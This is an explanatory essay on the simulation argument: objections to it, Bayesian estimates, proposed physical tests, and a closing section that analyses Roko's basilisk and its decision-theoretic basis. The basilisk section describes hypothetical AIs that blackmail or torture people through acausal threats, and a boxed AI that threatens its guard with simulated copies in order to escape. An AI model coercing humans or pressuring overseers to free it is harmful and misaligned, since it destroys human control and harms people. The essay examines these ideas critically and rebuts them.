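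Part of Weatherson's case is a logical puzzle about a perfectly rational woman who stubbed her toe last night while rocking in a chair, drinking beer, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens. He invents the word "suman" for anyone who is either a human who has had such an evening or a simulated person who hasn't. Because hardly anyone else has had such an evening, nearly all sumans are simulated people and nearly all simulated people are sumans. If more than 90% of people are simulated, more than 85% are sumans.

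The woman doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman either. If she applies indifference to both questions, her credence is above 0.9 that she is simulated and above 0.85 that she is a suman. Her credence that she is both must then be above 0.75. But a simulated suman, by definition, never had that evening, so her credence that she had it must be below 0.25, even though she clearly remembers it. Indifference therefore can't apply to every property a person is unsure of.

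The obvious remedy is to allow indifference about being simulated and forbid it about being a suman. Weatherson argues, correctly, that no rule based on logical form can draw that line, because each word can be defined in terms of the other. But this seems to prove too much. We could cause the same trouble in the DNA case by inventing an equally contrived word for people who either lack the sequence and have had such an evening, or carry it and haven't, yet 60% would still be the sensible answer about the DNA. Using indifference therefore takes some judgement about which properties are natural.

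His other objection is more serious. Indifference is reasonable only if your evidence favours neither answer, and Weatherson doubts that your evidence about whether you are simulated is neutral. On some theories of knowledge, your evidence includes the things you perceive, not just how they look to you. Someone who sees a real dagger then has different evidence from someone who has the matching experience in a simulation, even if the second person can't tell. On another theory, your evidence includes the stimulation of your eyes, and a simulated person has no eyes. Weatherson also notes that having no reason to think our evidence favours one side is different from having a reason to think it favours neither. He concludes only that someone who knows that most people are simulated can still be confident that she isn't without breaking any rule of rationality.

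Bostrom answered him in 2005, agreeing that indifference governs a person's credence only before she takes her own evidence into account. In his FAQ he adds that the argument lets us start out confident of our ordinary beliefs and then offers specific, empirical reasons to revise them, whereas arguments about brains in vats begin from general doubt about the world. That describes the argument fairly, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that seeing her own hands already settles the matter. The disagreement is about what evidence is, a question philosophers were debating long before the simulation argument.

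Another objection is that indifference could lead to a worse conclusion than that we are simulated. A paper that Bostrom summarises on his website argues that simulated people may be outnumbered by "freak observers", momentary conscious brain-states that form by chance out of scattered matter. Physicists call them Boltzmann brains. They are extremely rare, but a universe that lasts long enough could produce any number of them. If they do outnumber simulated people, and we set our credence by counting, we should conclude that we are freak observers. A common reply is that anyone who believed this would have no reason to trust the physics behind the belief, since her memories of learning physics would be accidents too.

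### Whether the argument undermines itself

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2012) makes a similar complaint about the simulation argument in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, where he argues that Bostrom is selectively sceptical of his evidence. Bostrom relies on physics to estimate the power of future computers, but to apply the indifference principle he has to suppose that nothing a person has observed bears on whether she is simulated. She then can't even count the sight of her hands as evidence that she has physical hands. Birch asks how anyone could know the physical limits of computation without knowing that she has physical hands.

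In his FAQ, Bostrom replies that the disjunction is true whether or not we live in a simulation. If we do, the underlying reality must allow simulations, and the third proposition is true. If we don't, our evidence about computers describes the real world, and the original reasoning works.

Birch had already answered an earlier version of this reply. He says that our living in a simulation wouldn't show that most people do. The laws of physics outside may differ from the ones we observe, and our simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person. The third proposition in the 2003 paper is about nearly everyone, so it doesn't follow from our living in a simulation. The FAQ words it as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", which makes the inference look easier than it is.

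Birch argues that the simulators only have to give one person the impression that powerful computers exist. They needn't run those computers inside the simulation, so the power of our computers doesn't set even a minimum for the power of theirs.

Bostrom could retreat to the weaker conclusion that either we live in a simulation or one of the three propositions is true. Birch grants him this for the sake of argument, but denies that it tells us what credence to have. In his revised version of the DNA example, you read that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you also learn that only non-carriers reliably receive the true figure. If you have no reason to think you are a non-carrier, you have no reason to believe the 60%. If you do have a reason, you have other evidence about your own DNA, and you shouldn't simply adopt the population figure. He thinks a person reading about the future of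 computing is in the same position, because she can trust what she reads only if she isn't simulated.

Bostrom's two cases help defend the disjunction, but they don't answer this objection, which concerns the step from the disjunction to a credence. But Birch's side of the argument has an awkward consequence. Suppose someone trusts the physics, expects posthuman civilisations to run huge numbers of simulations and is sure she doesn't live in one. She must believe she belongs to a tiny minority of people with experiences like hers. If Weatherson is right about evidence, she may even know this, but nearly everybody in the majority would feel just as sure that they weren't simulated.

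### Kipping's calculation

In 2016 Elon Musk said there is a one in billions chance that we live in "base reality", outside any simulation. The astronomer David Kipping objected that this figure assumes the first two propositions are false. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, Kipping (2020) combines those two propositions into a single "physical hypothesis", under which nobody ever creates simulated realities. The rival hypothesis is that one base reality gives rise to some number of simulated ones, N_sim. Because no evidence favours either hypothesis, he gives each a prior probability of one half.

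If the physical hypothesis is true, we are certainly in base reality. If the rival is true, we are in one of N_sim + 1 realities, and only one of them is the base. The probability that we are in base reality is therefore

½ × 1 + ½ × 1/(N_sim + 1)

With 100 simulations, the probability that we are not in a simulation is about 0.505, and the probability that we are is about 0.495. This matches the earlier example because the calculation is the same. As N_sim grows, the probability that we live in a simulation approaches one half but never reaches it, because we assigned half of the total probability to the physical hypothesis at the start.

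Kipping then takes into account that humans haven't created any simulations with conscious people in them. This is certain under the physical hypothesis and nearly certain under the rival hypothesis, in which each level of nested simulation has less computing power and most realities are at the bottom, where there isn't enough left to create another. The observation therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly changes the result. One weakness of his model is that it leaves out a base civilisation that hasn't run any simulations yet, which is what we would be if we are real and our descendants go on to run them.

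If humans created such a simulation, the physical hypothesis would be false and the rival hypothesis would have to be true. By Kipping's calculation, we would then almost certainly live in a simulation ourselves.

Bostrom told *Scientific American*, for its article *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, that the result doesn't conflict with his argument, which asserts only that at least one of his three original propositions is true. But he called Kipping's use of indifference "rather shaky". He said one could just as well give each of the three propositions a probability of one third, or divide the possibilities some other way and get any result one liked. With one third each and 100 simulations, the probability of living in a simulation drops to about 0.33. Someone who started with 90% on the hypothesis that simulations exist would get about 0.89.

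The complaint is justified. Kipping's formula correctly turns a prior into an answer, but the "less than one half" comes from the prior he chose. He acknowledges that the prior is open to challenge and suspects that even one half is too generous, because a hierarchy of simulated realities is a more complicated hypothesis than a single physical one. Bostrom's complaint applies to some uses of indifference more than others. The DNA example has a known population and asks only which member of it you are, whereas Kipping has no population of universes in which to count how often simulations occur.

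Bostrom is less committed to the simulation hypothesis than his reputation suggests. In the FAQ he gives it a "substantial probability" and says he tends not to name a number, partly because that could suggest more precision than he has. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in *Analysis*, attributes an estimate of about 20% to one of his papers from 2005.

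## Whether the simulation hypothesis can be tested

Bostrom denies that the simulation hypothesis is unfalsifiable. He points out in his FAQ that the simulators could make a window pop up in front of you, telling you that you live in a computer simulation, or bring you out into their own world. Either event would come close to proving the hypothesis, but no experiment can make the window appear, because that is up to the simulators.

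He also describes indirect evidence that people could gather for themselves. Since at least one of his three propositions is true, evidence against two of them supports the third. If we discovered a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, the first proposition would become more probable and the simulation hypothesis less so. If our civilisation came close to technological maturity with no clear danger in sight, the first proposition would become less probable and the other two more so.

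Suppose someone assumes that only one of the three propositions is true and gives each a credence of one third. She then learns something that is four times as probable if civilisations like ours die out as under either of the other propositions. Her credence that such civilisations die out rises to 4/6, or about 67%, and her credence that she lives in a simulation falls from 33% to about 17%.

The hypothesis is therefore testable, although Bostrom doubts that any simple experiment in the near future could show which of the three propositions is true. Birch's objection also applies to the indirect evidence. If we are simulated, the dangers we discover may exist only in the simulation, and we may learn nothing from them about the civilisations outside it.

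### Why confirmation is easier to imagine than refutation

The simulation hypothesis is an existence claim, like the claim that there is a black swan somewhere, so a failed search can't refute it. A message in the sky that everyone could read would be strong evidence of simulators, but its absence is only weak evidence against them, because simulators might not want to announce themselves.

The simulation hypothesis does not specify what kind of computer the simulators use, what physical laws they live under or what shortcuts they take. Clear evidence of any one method of simulation would support the hypothesis, but refuting it would require ruling out every method. To get a definite prediction, physicists have to add assumptions about how the simulation works. If the prediction fails, a supporter can reject those assumptions and keep the hypothesis.

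Strange personal experiences are also weak evidence for the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom is very sceptical of people who report "glitches in the Matrix", since hallucinations, faulty memories and fraud would produce such reports whether or not we were simulated.

### A grid in space

Physicists already simulate regions of the universe a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres) to calculate how the strong nuclear force acts inside protons and neutrons. In these simulations, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, asked what we might observe if someone had simulated our universe on such a grid.

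They assumed a cubic grid and the simplest way to represent particles on it, because early simulators would presumably choose whatever needed the least computing. In these calculations, the computing required grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the box and b is the distance between neighbouring points. Halving b therefore multiplies the computing required by about 64.

A grid can't carry waves shorter than about twice its spacing. Since shorter waves mean higher energies, the grid would limit how much energy a particle can have. Cosmic rays, particles that reach Earth from space, can have energies of about 10²⁰ electronvolts, so any grid must be fine enough to allow them. From this, Beane and colleagues calculated that the spacing must be at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres (an inverse spacing of at least about 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts in natural units). This limit is about 100 million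 times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect their present theories of space to fail, so a much finer grid remains possible.

They also proposed a way to detect a grid. A cubic grid isn't the same in every direction, just as a diagonal line on a screen looks more jagged than a horizontal one. Ordinary physics predicts that protons with more than about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts lose energy when they collide with radiation left over from the Big Bang, so the energies we observe should have a cut-off. On a grid, the cut-off would depend on the direction a particle came from, as Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of advanced technology in the universe.

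A pattern that matched the axes of a cube would be strong evidence that space is a grid rather than smooth, but weaker evidence for a simulation, because space might have a grid structure that nobody built. Beane and colleagues say physicists have shown little interest in a natural grid, partly because it would need many finely adjusted quantities to agree with experiments. They think a simulated grid avoids this problem.

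Finding no pattern would count only against fairly coarse grids of this type. Bostrom sees little reason to expect superintelligent simulators to use such a crude technique, since human physicists already use improved methods that remove these traces. He also thinks a uniform grid across the whole observable universe would be absurdly wasteful. The proposal does test a version of the hypothesis, but one he already considered implausible.

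### Quantum systems that are hard to simulate

Some news outlets reported in 2017 that scientists had proved we don't live in a simulation. They were describing *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem* (2017), in which the physicists Ringel and Kovrizhin tried to show that classical computers, meaning those that don't exploit quantum effects, can't efficiently simulate certain systems related to the quantum Hall effect. In this effect, the electrical conductance of a thin layer of electrons changes in precise steps when the magnetic field is strong.

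Quantum systems are hard to simulate because their descriptions grow exponentially with the number of particles. If each particle can be in two states, a full description of *n* particles takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists can often avoid storing all these numbers with a method called quantum Monte Carlo, which estimates the answer from random samples. But in some systems the positive and negative samples almost cancel out. If each sample is +1 or −1 and the true average is 0.001, it takes about a million samples before the random error is as small as the average. The average typically shrinks exponentially as the number of particles grows, so larger systems quickly become impractical to simulate this way. This is the "sign problem" in the paper's title.

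To conclude that nobody is simulating us, we would have to assume that the simulators use classical computers and calculate the quantum physics faithfully, and that computers in their world have the same limits as ours. Bostrom replies that they could use quantum computers. They could also give our instruments plausible readings without calculating the underlying physics.

Vidal and colleagues describe a possible test in the other direction. If physicists found that nature systematically avoids states that are too hard to compute, it might be because our universe runs on a limited computer. Their review also includes the suggestion that quantum particles lack definite states until someone measures them because the simulators are saving computing power. That suggestion is less useful because physicists knew about this behaviour long before anyone explained it this way, so the explanation has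 not yet passed a test.

### The energy a simulation would need

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, tried to refute the hypothesis by calculating how much energy a simulation would need. He found the number of bits using the Bekenstein bound, which is the most information that a region of a given size and energy can contain. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza took *T* to be 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space today, which makes the minimum about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. He multiplied this by the number of bits to get the energy needed just to start the simulation.

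| What is simulated | Smallest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Energy to start (ergs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

Simulating the visible universe in full detail would take more than 10³⁰ times the energy it contains, which is about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs. To simulate the Earth in full detail, the simulators would have to convert a whole cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, then use about as much energy again for each step.

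Vazza based the low-resolution case on neutrinos, particles that can pass through the Earth. Detectors have recorded one with an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimetres. He argued that any simulation coarser than this would conflict with our data. Starting this simulation would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But Vazza calculated that even a black hole, which could in theory be the most powerful computer, couldn't run it fast enough, and he concluded that this version is impossible too.

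His figures for full detail may be far too high, because the Bekenstein bound is a maximum and the Earth may contain much less information than it allows. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so his figure works out at roughly 10²⁵ bits per atom. His argument about speed also has a weakness, because people inside a slow simulation wouldn't notice the delay. Their thoughts would slow down with everything else. Slowness doesn't make such a simulation impossible, though it is a good reason not to run many of them.

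Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on the paper in the same journal. In *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an article about their commentary, they accept that Vazza's conclusions are probably correct but say the hypothesis he refuted isn't Bostrom's. Bostrom's simulators need only convince the people inside the simulation, so they could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and fill in other small details when somebody looks. They would have to simulate only what the detector shows, not a neutrino's journey through the planet.

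Vazza had anticipated this reply. He argued that once several people share a consistent world and do experiments in it, the computing power needed would "quickly escalate" to the level of simulating a planet. Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has made a more detailed argument, which Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) summarise in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*. She says we can't generally ignore small-scale processes and still get the large-scale ones right. Climate scientists replace small processes with approximations, but they need observations of the real climate to check them. Simulators who fill in details on demand would also need a program that recognises conscious beings, works out what they are about to examine and supplies the details without visible inconsistency. Bostrom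 replies that the simulators could read people's intentions from their simulated brains. If something went wrong, they could edit memories or restart from a saved point.

His reply makes simulation on demand easier to imagine, but it doesn't show how much computing such a simulation would take. Edge and Brown themselves say that someone should investigate what resources simulating experience would require. Until someone does, we can't use Vazza's figures to judge whether the less demanding kind of simulation is feasible.

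Vazza's method also assumes that the simulators' universe has laws like ours. According to Edge and Brown, Vazza concedes that science cannot test for simulators whose universe has entirely different laws, "even in theory". He compares us to conscious characters in the arcade game *Pac-Man*, who could never work out that gravity or a third dimension exists.

### The argument from undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make the strongest claim, that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible". They treat a complete theory of physics as a set of axioms, or basic assumptions, with rules for deriving results from them. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, there are true statements it can't prove. They infer that some physical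 facts lie beyond any algorithm, or step-by-step procedure a computer could follow, so a complete account of the universe would need a non-algorithmic part. Since every simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that none could reproduce the universe.

They cite several results about physical systems as support. One is that no algorithm can decide, for every possible quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up.

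Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, answers with Conway's Game of Life, a simple program that runs on a grid of squares, each either alive or dead. At every step, a living square survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead square comes to life if it has exactly three. All other squares die or stay dead. Some questions about the game are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. But a computer can run the game without answering that question, by counting each square's living neighbours and applying the rules at each step.

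Redden argues that Gödel's theorem limits what we can prove about a system, not whether a computer can run it. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that nature must solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next. Redden says there is no evidence that any physical process does this.

This objection seems decisive against the published argument. The result about energy gaps doesn't answer it, because the proof concerns idealised materials of unlimited size, whereas physicists measure finite samples. Even if some law of nature were impossible to compute exactly, the simulators might only need an approximation good enough for our instruments.

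### What it costs to assume that simulators hide the evidence

The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, in *Could We Force the Universe to Crash?*, imagines testing the hypothesis by building simulated worlds whose inhabitants build their own simulations, and so on, until the computer running our world runs out of memory. If nothing happened, he says, it might be because the simulators had installed safeguards. If we found it strangely impossible to build simulated worlds at all, that could also be a sign that we live in one. But the simulators might have foreseen this and sent us recordings from other simulations to make us think ours were working.

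Bostrom thinks the simulators could easily keep us from finding out that we live in a simulation. They could prevent anomalies, keep anomalies from having visible effects, or edit the memories of anyone who noticed one. He points out that our brains usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, even when the dream is bizarre.

The assumption that simulators would hide the simulation has some independent support. Anyone able to simulate conscious people could probably also alter their memories, and researchers studying how their ancestors lived would have a reason to keep the simulated people unaware of the experiment. But the more confident someone is that simulators would hide the simulation, the less she can learn from any test.

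Suppose a person has a credence of 20% that we live in a simulation. An experiment would find traces of it 80% of the time if the simulators weren't hiding them, and never if they were, or if there were no simulation. The experiment finds nothing. If she is certain that simulators wouldn't hide the traces, her credence falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.84 ≈ 4.8%

If she thinks there is a 90% chance that they would, the probability of finding nothing in a simulation is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, and her credence falls only to about 18.7%. If she is certain that they would, her credence stays at 20% because the experiment has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she can't regard it as a test. Her 20% has to come from something else, such as Bostrom's argument about the number of simulated people.

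In *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008), Clément Vidal argues that if we can't distinguish a simulated world from a real one, the two are identical and the hypothesis "seems useless". The two would still differ, because a simulated world runs on a computer that some civilisation built, even if we can never detect either. But Vidal is largely right that the hypothesis isn't useful. Bostrom himself says that it has no very radical implications for how to live, and that people who think they may be simulated should still brush their teeth and be kind to others.

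### Whether a successful test would be dangerous

The philosopher Preston Greene argued in 2020 that we should avoid testing whether we live in a simulation. As Bostrom presents the argument, the simulators may be running our world to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop. If we found clear evidence that we were simulated, our history would differ from theirs, because no unsimulated civilisation would make that discovery. The simulation would then be less useful to the simulators, and they might shut it down.

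Bostrom agrees that if an experiment could give clear evidence either way, we should probably not do it. But he doubts that anyone could design one, since the simulators could fake the result. He compares trying to "hack the simulation" with smashing two rocks together to cause a nuclear explosion, which is foolish because it can't work, and more so if it could. He sees no such danger in philosophical arguments about simulation, because unsimulated people would make the same arguments, so thinking about them wouldn't make our history differ from theirs.

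Greene's warning depends on what the simulators want. If they are running the simulation for entertainment, they might enjoy watching us find out. In Bostrom's account, they can also erase memories and return to a saved point, so they could undo the discovery instead of ending the simulation. Some danger remains, because they might still decide that interfering would spoil their data.

If Greene is right, the record of past tests is as hard to interpret as the record of extinction predictions, because a successful test might leave no one alive to report it.

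### Which versions observations can reach

Physicists have directly tested the version with a cubic grid, and the energies of cosmic rays rule out a coarse grid. Vazza's case against a fully detailed simulation is a calculation, not an observation, but it relies on well-supported physics and is convincing if the simulators' universe resembles ours. If someone already thought these versions unlikely, ruling them out hardly changes her credence in the simulation hypothesis. Suppose her credence in the hypothesis was 20%, including 1 percentage point for these versions. If she rules them out, it becomes 0.19/0.99, or about 19.2%.

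Simulators who fill in details on demand might make mistakes, so we could look for measurements that ought to agree but don't. Supporters of the simulation hypothesis would have to say in advance which disagreements to expect, because physicists regularly find discrepancies that turn out to come from faulty equipment or new physics.

If the simulators hide every trace, no experiment on our own world can reveal them. Bostrom's indirect evidence about the fate of civilisations could still make their existence more or less probable if their world is similar to ours. If their world has entirely different laws, we cannot infer what is possible there from what we learn about computers or the dangers facing civilisations here. No observation could then count for or against the hypothesis unless the simulators chose to reveal themselves.

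## Roko's basilisk and other scenarios of future punishment

Roko's basilisk has frightened some readers, and a few have worried about it for a month or more, but they had no good reason to. The argument relies on several doubtful premises, and anyone can make the supposed threat pointless by ignoring it. It does raise a real question in decision theory, the study of rational choice, about whether a threat can influence someone who lives before the one making it exists.

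### The post and the ban

Roko published his post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", on 23 July 2010. RationalWiki's editors, who are openly hostile to LessWrong, quote it at length in their article on the affair. Roko was writing for people who gave money to reduce threats to human survival and felt guilty about not giving more. He suggested that they buy lottery tickets and commit to donating any winnings. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky had defended on LessWrong, some version of each buyer would win, and Roko thought this might count as doing their share.

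Roko wanted such a scheme partly because of the threat of punishment. The AI he had in mind would follow "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Roko feared that even this AI might threaten people who gave too little. He reported that this possibility had already given someone at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) terrible nightmares.

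Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and deleted the post, along with all the comments, within four hours of its publication. In his notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". A ban on discussing it lasted until October 2015.

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko was right. He said he had worried that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked, and that he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. This fits his angry comment of 2010, in which he doubted that anyone knew enough about a future AI to be vulnerable to such a threat. But that year he also wrote that he was banning the topic partly to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail, so critics have some grounds for saying that he took the general idea seriously.

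The ban made the post famous, an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. LessWrong users couldn't explain the post on their forum, so for several years most outsiders learned about it from RationalWiki. In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The ban also hid rebuttals. According to RationalWiki's editors, the deleted discussions were full of counterarguments, and distressed LessWrong readers wrote to the editors for help.

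Shortly after the ban ended, Rob Bensinger wrote in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) that he knew of no one who had used the argument to raise money, although many articles described it that way. A user called Gerard had objected in the original discussion that threats of torture would bring the Singularity Institute a mob with pitchforks, not donations. Roko replied that he sided with the mob. Bensinger was defending his own forum, but the exchange supports him, since someone trying to raise money would hardly have done that. The older version of the story persists. In *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book presents the basilisk as a belief that comes from Yudkowsky's website.

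### How many people believed it

The best figures come from a survey of LessWrong users and former users in the spring of 2016. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports 3,083 respondents, about half of whom answered the questions on the basilisk. Of the 1,469 who said whether Roko's argument was correct, 75 (5.1%) said yes, 339 (23.1%) said it was correct but its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8%) said no.

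The true share of believers may be lower than 5%. A few people in any survey choose absurd answers, and eight of the 75 had also said they didn't know what the argument was. But some believers may have avoided the questions, which would make the true share higher. Since people chose whether to take part, the figures describe the respondents better than the whole community.

Worry was more common than belief, though the wording of the question made a large difference. About 21% said they had felt some anxiety about the basilisk, and more than half of those said they worried about everything. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying about it, 53% gave an answer other than "I haven't". Of the 804 people who reported any worry, 711 had worried for an hour or less, and 13 for a month or more.

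Some people did take the idea seriously. RationalWiki quotes Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director at MIRI, as writing in 2013 that it was foolish not to. But the survey doesn't support the claim that the forum as a whole believed in the basilisk. In Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a critic of the rationalists describes the basilisk as basically a meme for mocking them and says it isn't clear how seriously anyone took it.

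### The argument in six premises

Roko did not set his argument out formally. To get from a future AI to a reason for acting now, it needs something like these premises:

1. People will build a superintelligence of the kind he described.
2. It will value having existed sooner.
3. It will be able to recreate or simulate people from its past.
4. The suffering of a copy should concern the original person.
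5. Punishing people will pay, although the past is fixed.
6. This AI is more likely than AIs that would punish the opposite behaviour.

A few months after the ban, Roko wrote that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, and he mentioned a probability of about 1 in 500. Giving each of the six premises a credence of 0.35, assuming the earlier ones are true, produces roughly that figure, but 0.35 is far too high for some of them.

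### Whether a benevolent AI would punish anyone

Somebody may well build a superintelligence, but Roko's argument requires one that wants to have existed sooner and is willing to torture people to bring that about. He expected a benevolent AI to want to have existed sooner because about 150,000 people die every day, and an AI that could have saved them would regret each day of delay.

An AI might wish it had been built sooner without being willing to torture people over it. Roko thought the punishment would be unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian", since the AI would be hurting a few people to save many. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that tortured people for not helping would not be friendly, because torture and blackmail go against ordinary human values. He said that if he had expected a design to behave this way, he would have built a different AI. His reply is convincing for an AI that shares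 most human values, but it doesn't cover one that only adds up lives and suffering, or one that cares nothing for people and wishes it had been built sooner so it could pursue its own goals.

The novelist Charles Stross objected that if a superintelligence develops by improving itself from a simpler program, people today will have contributed to it only very indirectly. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having a child. His objection shows that the punishment would be unfair, which Roko had already admitted. It also suggests that one person's help would advance the AI's arrival very little, so the AI would have little to gain by threatening that person.

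### Copies of people from the past

If the AI arrives after a person has died, it can punish only a copy. RationalWiki's editors argue that it couldn't make an accurate one, because the information it would need no longer exists. People now leave behind many messages, photographs and recordings, which an AI could use to imitate the way they talked. But these records contain little of what a person remembered or felt, so the result might be closer to an imitation than to a copy.

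A better defense of the argument assumes that the AI arrives while the person is still alive. The AI could then punish the person rather than a copy, so the third and fourth premises are unnecessary. People who expect a superintelligence soon can therefore avoid the puzzles about simulation, but they still have to explain why the AI would punish anyone.

Everyone else would need a reason to care about a copy's pain. Yudkowsky holds that an exact copy of a person would be that person, because identity depends on a pattern of information and not on a particular body. Many of the people upset by the basilisk seem to share this view. Philosophers have long disagreed about it, and no experiment could settle it, because a perfect copy would insist that it was the original whether or not it was right.

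Someone who rejects Yudkowsky's view might still care about the copy as they would about a stranger, but that concern is a poor reason to obey the AI. A person who wants to protect others from a torturing AI should try to stop anyone from building one, which was Roko's own conclusion.

### Newcomb's problem and threats from the future

The obvious objection is that once the AI exists, torturing people can't make it exist any sooner and would only waste resources. Roko's answer depends on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

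A very reliable predictor shows you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted you would take both. Suppose its predictions are right 99% of the time. People who take only the opaque box get an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both get an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

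Causal decision theory, the standard account among philosophers, recommends taking both boxes. The predictor has already filled them, so whatever the opaque one contains, taking both gives you $1,000 more. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box. On his account, your choice and the prediction follow from the same reasoning, so you should choose as if you were also deciding the prediction.

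In Roko's scenario, the AI is in the position of the person choosing a box, and people living today are the predictors. An AI that follows causal decision theory will not punish anyone, because punishment cannot change the past. But one that follows Yudkowsky's theory might reason that people in the past predicted its decision accurately, and that it should therefore punish. This is an acausal threat, which works only because the threatened person predicts it, with no message or other causal contact between the two.

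It can be sensible to commit yourself to a policy that will leave you worse off later. *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) tells a story in which God tosses a coin and then asks you for $5. Had the coin landed the other way, He would have given you $1 million, but only if you were the sort of person who pays when asked. Most people refuse, since paying can no longer gain them anything. But someone designing an AI before the toss would want it to pay. If God always predicts correctly, an AI that pays can expect 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5, or nearly half a million dollars. We therefore can't dismiss the basilisk merely by saying that a rational AI never accepts a loss for the sake of something already settled.

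### Why refusal removes the incentive

The comparison with Newcomb's problem fails because that problem assumes a predictor who is almost never wrong. In Roko's scenario, the predictor is a human, who would have to predict a superintelligence well enough that the prediction depends on what the AI will really do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge needed to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried.

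A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose the AI gains *G* whenever one more person helps, and pays *C* to punish a person who doesn't. Let *n* be the fraction of people who still don't help. Let *d* be the increase in a person's probability of helping that comes from the AI's *really* being a punisher, and not just from the person's fear that it might be. A policy of punishing people pays only if

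d × G > n × C

A superintelligence might need very few of its resources to punish people. If *G* is a million times as large as *C* and nearly everyone refuses, *d* needs to be only about one in a million for punishment to be worthwhile. Saying that punishment wastes resources is therefore not enough to defeat the argument, and we have to ask whether *d* is above zero at all.

If people can't tell an AI that will punish them from one that won't, they are equally afraid in both cases, and *d* is zero. The AI then does best by never punishing anyone. Some of Roko's defenders reply that we don't need to understand all of a superintelligence, only the simple piece of reasoning that leads it to punish. But the AI could go through that reasoning and then discard the conclusion, and nobody today could tell whether it would.

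*d* is also zero if people refuse to give in regardless of what they predict. Nobody has a reason to carry out a threat that never works, and an AI that could predict people well enough to threaten them would also predict their refusal. *d* could be negative, because a threat may turn people against whoever makes it. Gerard made this point about the mob, and Roko himself responded to the threat by opposing the AI.

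The AI might try to get around this by committing itself to punish people even if they refuse. Yudkowsky has discussed a similar contest of commitment in a game where two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky's strategy is to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split. No one has proved that a strategy like this defeats every kind of blackmail, and decision theorists don't yet have a complete theory that does. But people don't need one to ignore a threat that nobody has made.

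An AI might punish its opponents for a more ordinary reason: to deter others from resisting while it still needed people's cooperation, much as dictators do. This kind of punishment would work causally and would be dangerous, but the AI would have to announce the threat to people who could still respond. Someone who had read about the basilisk years earlier would be in no more danger than anyone else.

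### Whether the reader might already be a copy

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong post, leaves out the acausal threat to try to avoid these difficulties. It describes a future AI that has filled the universe with simulated people who are wondering whether to help create such simulations, and that punishes those who answer no. It then raises the possibility that a reader wondering about this now might be one of them. Stuart Armstrong had described a related scenario in February 2010, before Roko's post, in which an AI locked in a computer by its makers threatens to simulate its guard many times over, and adds that the guard may already be one of the simulations.

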